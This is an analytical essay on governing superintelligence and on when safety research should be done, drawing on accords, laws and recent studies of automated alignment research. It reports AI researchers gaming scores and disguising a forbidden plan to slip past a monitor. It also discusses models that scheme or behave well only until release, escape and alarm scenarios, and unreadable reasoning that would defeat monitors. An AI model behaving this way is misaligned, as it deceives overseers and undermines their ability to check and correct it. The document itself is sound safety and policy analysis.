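None of these arrangements deals properly with the population criterion. Competing firms would be tempted to create as many digital workers as they could profitably run. A government might restrain them, but it could also profit from the work. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a rule that would stop people from gaining votes by copying digital minds. Anyone who created a new mind would split their vote with it, so a person who made 999 copies would share one vote with all of them. They also suggest that anyone who creates a mind should first set aside enough money for it to live well. Whoever controls the first superintelligence could easily adopt such rules, and people should make them a condition of that control.

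Every arrangement for controlling superintelligence involves a trade-off between acting quickly and consulting widely. Companies and national projects can decide in a day, but much then depends on the character of a few people. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, where commanders must use their own judgement. A consortium would consult more people but might act too late. Slowing development would give the more inclusive arrangements time to work.

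### What binds developers in late 2026

Some AI developers have unusual charters. In 2025, Bostrom noted that various AI companies had some combination of nonprofit control, limits on profit and promises to step aside for a competing AGI project under certain conditions. Others are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Such a charter lets directors turn down money for ethical reasons, and shareholders can sue if the company neglects its purpose. But it doesn't ensure that directors will make wise decisions, and directors and major shareholders can usually amend it.

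The White House accord adds little to this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement by six companies to adopt four layers of safety checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it is also voluntary.

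Even if every company kept to the accord, it would mostly address the control problem. Companies would watch for dangerous abilities and stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, but a model that helped its owner seize power on request would be doing what its owner intended. The outside auditors would be more useful if they also looked for secret loyalties and checked who could use the strongest models.

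On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, so the term now covers today's chatbots in official American usage. Business Standard reports that a federal definition was due within 60 days. Crowell & Moring reports that a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force" would report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of 4 October. Any bargain about superintelligence should define the term by what a system can do, since signatories could otherwise dispute its meaning.

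The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developers of general-purpose models and have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but the Commission can't easily stop an American company from using that model in its own data centres. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York has passed a similar law. These laws help outsiders see what companies are doing, but none of them settles who may own superintelligence or how the owner must share it.

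The strongest powers over American developers belong to the federal government. According to Bostrom, the president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign investors, cap their holdings or restrict their votes. Presidents could use these powers to stop a reckless company. But the powers don't limit the government itself, and they could also give a president control of the best AI and keep foreigners from owning a share of it.

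No treaty commits the United States or China to share superintelligence, or the wealth it creates, with the other.

### Which arrangements would survive

An arrangement survives the transition to superintelligence if its enforcers can still enforce it after one party has become much stronger. Voluntary accords fail this test because nobody can enforce them even now. A windfall promise or a charter is somewhat better because a court can enforce it, but only while the company obeys courts.

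National laws would probably restrain a company for longer than many people fear. A state can cut off a data centre's electricity and arrest its managers, and a company would need a very large and sudden advantage to prevent that. Laws are much less likely to restrain a government that has superintelligence, because the officials who enforce the laws work for that government. This is the best reason to keep development out of a single national project, and to give legislatures and courts their own access to advanced AI before the executive depends on it.

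Joint ownership would survive a slow transition, in which the leading company kept needing investors, suppliers and foreign customers. In a fast transition, joint ownership would need shared keys or computers spread over several countries. These could give the other parties some leverage over a winner that no longer cared about its reputation, but only while the winner needed the hardware they controlled. An AI trained to uphold the bargain might protect it the longest, but it would also be the most dangerous safeguard to get wrong, and nobody yet knows how to build one that rivals could trust.

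Of the five arrangements, having several companies under common safety laws, with owners in many countries, looks like the best starting point. This arrangement needs no new world organization, and no single person would control everything at the outset. Its great weakness is racing between the companies, so it would also need an enforceable limit on how fast they develop AI. If evidence of danger persuaded the United States and China to end their separate projects, a consortium would be better.

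While each party still thinks it might lose, the parties have to agree on a minimum share of the wealth for everyone and on who can stop the winner from taking that share away. They can settle the exact division later. If superintelligence makes the world as rich as Bostrom and colleagues imagine, the parties could argue about percentages for decades while everyone lived well.

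## Which safety and coordination research has to be done early

Many of the tools needed to enforce a bargain over superintelligence don't exist. Nobody can yet build an off switch that a superintelligence couldn't get around, or prove to a rival that an AI has no secret loyalties. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence either. Some of this research will be much easier in a few years, when AI can do more of the work, but research finished after a superintelligence is launched may come too late to matter.

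### When work is worth most

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than another, only one of which favours waiting.

The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Suppose someone spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that some other risk was worse, that a different part of AI was the dangerous one, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on laws. She could have chosen better by waiting. The history of AI since 2014 supports this. Ord pointed out in March 2026 that there were no large language models nine years earlier, so a researcher who had tried in 2014 to make one particular design safe would probably have picked the wrong one.

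The other four effects favour starting early:

- Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction, and changing it if not. If a field is training specialists in the wrong risk, each year of delay produces more of them.
- Self-improvement means making a person or organization permanently better at the work. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50.
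- Growth means using work now to get more workers or money later. Ord thinks that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord guessed that research done in 2014 on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He therefore advised people to spend more of the next decade on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and to do more of the specific research in later decades.

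That decade is over. Ord was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he thought most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His median for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, and he gives a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A movement that starts today has less time to grow, and safety researchers can now study models that may resemble the dangerous ones. So his reasoning supports putting much more effort into direct research now than it did in 2014.

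Even then, he thought some direct research was worth doing early, because it could show whether a danger was real and make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. One reader, commenting on the Global Priorities Project's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that people who do interesting research attract researchers, and that only talking about doing it attracts talkers instead.

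### Six years of steps in two years

Ord is least sure about serial depth, but a fast transition would make it very important. Suppose a project has six steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each takes a year however many people work on it. The project will take six years even with a thousand teams. If it starts two years before superintelligence arrives, only a third of it will be done by then.

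AI could shorten only the parts of each step that consist of thinking. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a project to build a device that proves to a rival state that a chip isn't training a new model. It splits the time for each step into thinking and everything else, and shows how long the step would take with AI that thinks ten times as fast as people.

| Step | Thinking | Building, testing or agreeing | Time with fast AI |
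|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the device must record | 12 months | none | 1.2 months |
| Design it | 10 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Manufacture and test prototypes | 4 months | 8 months | 8.4 months |
| Let experts try to fool it, then repair it | 6 months | 6 months | 6.6 months |
| Convince both governments that it isn't a spying device | 2 months | 10 months | 10.2 months |
| Try it in working data centres | 2 months | 10 months | 10.2 months |
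| Whole project | 36 months | 36 months | about 40 months |

The AI cuts the project from six years to about 3.3, and even an infinitely fast AI would need three. In general, if a fraction f of the work is thinking and AI speeds that part up by a factor s, the project takes

6 × (1 − f + f/s) years.

With s = 10, the project fits into two years only if thinking makes up at least 74% of the work.

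It can make sense for people to do work that AI will soon do much better, because slower work depends on it. AI would finish the first two steps in about four months instead of two years, but the slow steps can't start until those two are done. Suppose the fast AI is five years away. If people start now, they will have finished five steps by then and will need another ten months, compared with another 40 months if they wait for the AI.

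Cheap AI labour might reduce some of this delay by starting a step before the previous one finishes and preparing for every result it might have. If each step has ten possible results, preparing one step ahead takes ten teams, but preparing five steps ahead takes 100,000. AI could also replace some experiments with simulations. It would probably speed up agreement between governments less, since a state that distrusts its rival has little reason to trust the rival's AI.

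All this depends on how long real chains of research are. Ord notes that chains in business examples seem to last a couple of years at most, and that starting early increases the risk of working on the wrong problem. So serial depth is a reason to identify and start the projects with long chains, but not to start everything at once.

### The case for waiting

A developer might accept all of this and still want to leave most safety research until later. The argument goes:

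1. The system that might be dangerous doesn't exist yet, so nobody can study it.
2. Methods that work on weaker systems may not work on it.
3. Once developers can build AGI, safety research will speed up, as Bostrom assumes in his launch-date models.
4. By then, AI will do research far more cheaply than people can.
5. So money and talent saved now will buy much more safety later.

The fourth premise is already partly true. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that an automated safety researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, $1.5 million buys 10,000 hours of human work or 375,000 hours of AI work. A funder who expects AI to be good enough soon would need a strong reason to buy the human hours.

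One such reason would be that AI can't do the most important parts of the research, or can't do them soon enough. There is now some evidence on both sides.

### What automated researchers have done

Chen and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattering users and giving in to tricks that get around safety rules. For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. They could also read one another's results.

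A method's score on each test was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of one gap and 10% of the other would score 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. They threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

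The AI researchers made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also improved the model on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They needed several tests per fault, because their methods didn't generalize when they had only one to aim at.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The AI researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and giving them a human idea to start from didn't help.

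This comparison favors the AI. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, whereas the AI's figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. If random error moves each score by about three points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods will look about eight points better than it is. On three of the seven faults, the AI also had little to beat, because no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. They suggest that people build the tests, AI search for promising methods, and people then refine what it finds.

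A smaller trial came closer to what developers hope to do with superintelligence, which is to have a weaker AI align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for 60 hours' work, but the two models were almost equally capable, and the trial provides little evidence about faults that the audit didn't cover.

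Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some copied the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the winning methods came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

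These results strongly support leaving work to AI when people already know the fault, can measure it and can run a trial quickly. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which may have faults that nobody has seen or thought to test for. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each trial took a week instead of half an hour, five AI researchers would need 30 weeks for 150 trials, however fast they thought. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Testing a hundred faults in small models instead of ten wouldn't show whether the results apply to superintelligence, because none of those models could plan to behave well only until its release.

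### Where they still need people

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said its agents now did about three days' work for each day worked by its human researchers.

But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI to do the classifying. The company hopes to automate safety research, but it also warned that it couldn't assume progress in safety would keep pace with capability, which gives supporters of waiting a reason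 for doubt.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that human direction. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. The researchers who wrote those two papers then marked the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

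The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

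Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents failed in similar ways on both papers, and a different model, made by OpenAI, repeated almost all of the same mistakes on one of them. Developers have released stronger models since, so it would be rash to plan on agents staying this bad.

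The results are fairly consistent. Agents do well when someone gives them a good measure of success, and badly when they have to decide what to try or notice that an approach has failed. Waiting for AI labour looks sensible if aligning superintelligence is mostly a matter of improving scores on good tests, but much riskier if it takes a new idea or a judgement that no test can replace.

### Mistakes that people would miss

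Even much better AI researchers could lead people astray. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could persuade developers to launch a dangerous AI even if the AI researchers weren't trying to sabotage anything. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

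1. Somebody has to judge from the research whether the next AI is safe.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because letting the AI loose to see what it does might be catastrophic. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests.
3. Deciding how much those substitutes show is a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria for success, and people are often wrong about it.
4. Training AI to satisfy human judges removes the mistakes they notice and leaves those they don't.
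5. So AI could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors.

People make such errors too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "ether", and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They had decades to correct their mistake, but a developer who is wrong about superintelligence may have no chance to do so.

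AI errors may also be harder to find than human ones. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. There will be far more research to check, and some arguments may be too hard for any person to follow.

The errors may also be connected, because the AI researchers share their training and many of their assumptions. Suppose people think a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study would clear any safe model but would also miss a scheming one half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten studies depend on the same false assumption and so would miss every scheming model. The chance that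 the model is scheming is then about 17%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly change it.

Bowkis and colleagues show that automated safety research could fail without anyone noticing, though they don't estimate how likely that is. Anyone who plans to rely on AI for this research therefore has good reason to learn how to check its work first. Researchers can start now by giving agents the records of a finished project and seeing whether they reach the right conclusion, or by having non-experts supervise work that experts can mark afterwards. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team finds.

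### What to start now and what to leave

The table sorts the main kinds of research by how much of the work AI is likely to speed up and how much depends on slower things.

| Research | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify agreements | Theory and design | Making devices, trial inspections, building trust | Start now |
| Security against theft | Finding and fixing software flaws | Replacing equipment, vetting staff | Start now |
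| Tests and safety cases | Writing and running tests | Agreeing how much evidence is enough | Start now, update for each system |
| Ways to check AI research | Running the trials | Finding out which checks people can trust | Before relying on AI research |
| Institutions | Drafting rules | Passing laws, hiring and practice | Start now |
| Theory with many steps | Proofs and calculations | Choosing the right questions | Start now, leave parts to AI |
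| Fixes for one system | Nearly all of it | A final check by people | When the system exists |

Verification needs one of the longest sequences of preparatory steps, since inspectors have to find out where chips are and what they are doing. Ord told Wiblin about one idea, a chip that tracks its location and shuts down if it can't report it. Older chips will still be running after this one is designed. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip includes the device, the older chips will provide 40% of all computing power after one year and 16% after two. A government that wants the device for a treaty in 2030 therefore needs factories to be building it into new chips by about 2028, and the research has to start before the treaty talks do.

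Security has to come early because nobody can recover stolen model weights. AI can already help find weaknesses in software, but a company can't replace its locks, networks and chips as quickly as its software.

### Safety cases

Developers also need safety cases, which bring together the evidence about a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

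Suppose a developer claims that its staff can safely use a new model for research. It might argue that the model can't do serious harm without leaving its test environment, that it can't leave without triggering an alarm, and that an alarm will stop it in time. Each step needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out or to avoid the monitors. A critic can then dispute one step without disputing the rest. The third step would have been false in OpenAI's September incident, because the alarm worked but the automatic stop didn't, a fault that a practice run might have revealed.

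This argument wouldn't justify releasing the model's weights, because the developer's alarms don't protect anyone from a copy on someone else's computer.

Much of a safety case can't be completed until the system exists and can be tested. But developers and regulators can decide now what a case must cover, how strong the evidence must be and who may reject it. If they leave these decisions until a model is ready for release, the developer will have a financial reason to prefer a low standard. Developers and regulators can also learn to show which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues mention existing methods for mapping these dependencies, though nobody knows whether they would work for thousands of studies written by AI.

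Work on tests also needs to start early. The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' study could improve a model only because people had already built several good tests for each fault. Those tests will need replacing as models improve, but without practice in building tests, people would have few to give AI researchers when a new fault appears.

### Institutions, norms and theory

A plan to use AI for safety research during a pause must also reserve computing power for that research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, its Astra experiments' use of computing power fell by 59% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Unless a company decides beforehand that safety research will get the freed computing power, other projects will probably take it.

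Some research is dangerous enough that people should agree early not to do it. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people and monitoring programs look for bad intentions. Ord argues in the interview with Wiblin that a method that made AI more capable by making its reasoning unreadable could be one of the most harmful pieces of research ever done. He would like researchers to view it as they view human cloning, which people could probably do but don't want to. He may be too hopeful, because a company can gain more from a better model than from a cloned person. If so, the norm needs to exist before the method does, because companies will find it much harder to give up a method their competitors already use.

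It is harder to say how early theoretical work has to start, because it often has the longest chains of steps but is also nearly all thinking, which AI could speed up the most. In the six-step example, AI finished the purely theoretical step in about five weeks. So a long chain isn't enough reason to start early. It also matters whether anyone can check the result and whether slower work has to wait for it. AI can reasonably take over proofs that a computer can verify. People should start sooner on questions such as what it would mean for an AI to be honest about something no human understands, because an AI with the wrong definition could prove many true theorems that aren't about honesty.

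Ord told Wiblin in July that AI could prove statements within existing mathematics but couldn't yet create new theories the way Claude Shannon did when he founded information theory. AI may learn to do that too, but until then people will have to supply the questions, some of which may take years to find.

Fixes for a particular system are among the least urgent research to do early. A company that wants its next model to flatter users less can wait until it has the model, then have AI systems try a hundred methods over a weekend. A method perfected by hand on this year's model may not apply to next year's. Fixing today's models still helps the people who use them, and researchers learn from doing it, but a good test is more useful preparation for superintelligence than another fix.

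### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

How much of this to do now also depends on when superintelligence will arrive, which nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work that helps if human-level AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes in 20 to 70 years. Most people then thought the later arrival much more likely. He argues that work for the earlier one might still be worth more, because fewer people would have had time to do it.

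He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand or so. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 to 20 years of research helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the first case. This gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S),

where v is the value of extra work, p is the probability of facing each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work that people will do before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on S came out 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable.

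In a second model, work done today also attracts more work later, and the effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially. An early 1% increase in the work on a problem then remains a 1% increase until the deadline. What matters is how much work people have already done, h, and the ratio becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The last term has a median of 3, so this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on L about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

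The exact figures are not very reliable. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and 153 with the highest. His more modest conclusion, that neither kind of work is so much more valuable that people should neglect the other, is more reliable.

Early arrival has also become more likely since 2015. If S and L were now equally likely and the other medians hadn't changed, work on S would be 15 times as valuable under the first model and three times as valuable under the second. But the other medians have surely changed. Many more people now work on the assumption that AGI is close, and their work lowers the first model's ratio. If they had quadrupled the total work on S, the ratio would drop from 15 to just under four.

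In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks that governments and academics still do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little for a late one. He gives the example of writing a book, which takes him about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He once thought it was too late to write another, but if there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A book that would have done three times as much good as his best short project is then still worth 2.4 times as much.

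The same reasoning applies to training a new generation of researchers or founding a field. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, allowing for an early arrival would make a quicker project the better choice about half the time.

Long projects should also depend as little as possible on how things stand today. By 2035, different companies may be leading, different governments may be in power, and the supply of chips may have changed. A method for inspecting any large data centre would probably still be useful, but a plan that relies on one company's chief executive might fail when he retires.

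Ord told Wiblin that he would rather have people specialize than have everyone prepare for every date when superintelligence might arrive. One engineer might spend this month testing whether a new model can escape, while another spends ten years on chips that rival states can trust. The first engineer's work would be most useful if superintelligence came soon, and the second's if it came late, so a funder who doesn't know the date has good reason to fund both.
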